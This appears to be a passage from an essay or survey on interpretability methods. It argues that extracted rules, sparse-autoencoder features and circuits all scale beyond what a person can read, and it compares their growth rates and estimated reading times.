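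Shiraishi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that KACS is easier to interpret as a whole because it has fewer rules or weights, and their caution is justified. Every prediction uses at least one rule for each function, so tracing a prediction means following at least 231 rules with ten inputs and 861 with 20. The outer rules also set conditions on unnamed totals. A physician would learn no more from a rule that applies when "total 7 is between 4.2 and 5.1" than from one about activation 1,407.

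### Features and circuits also multiply

Mechanistic methods also produce more material than a person can read. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (Dao and Lee, 2020) lists poor scaling as a disadvantage of extracted rules and decision trees, but it raises a similar objection to analysing neurons and layers, which takes too many visualisations to understand a single case. SAEs still have this problem. At one minute per feature, reading descriptions of the 24,576 features in one GPT-2 small dictionary would take about 410 hours, or ten working weeks. The reader would then know what the features respond to, but not what the network does with them.

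Circuits can look small because researchers often find them for one prompt at a time, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their 11-neuron circuit. A collection of circuits for everything a language model does would be enormous.

Still, the descriptions grow at different rates. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of descriptions and roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might interact. Rewriting a network's rules in terms of its inputs can multiply their number at every layer. In the earlier DeepRED example, one rule about two neurons became 972 rules about the inputs. If each layer had kept its own rules, there would have been 50 (1 + 7 + 42). A circuit also keeps the intermediate steps.

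Rule extraction can also keep intermediate conditions, as the layered programs of *xDNN(ASP)* do. The reader then has fewer rules to learn but more intermediate conditions. The example would have 16 such conditions, two in the upper layer and 14 in the lower one. At the 6 seconds per concept that Lage and colleagues measured, adding them seems worthwhile to remove 922 rules, provided that each condition stands for something a person can understand, which is unknown for most hidden neurons.

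A researcher can sometimes search the rules instead of reading them all. Singh and colleagues used a program to find the rules for OthelloGPT's neurons that fitted a particular diagonal, and a researcher could search a list of features or a large LCS population in a similar way. But the researcher has to know what pattern to search for, so a search will not reveal a rule that nobody expected.
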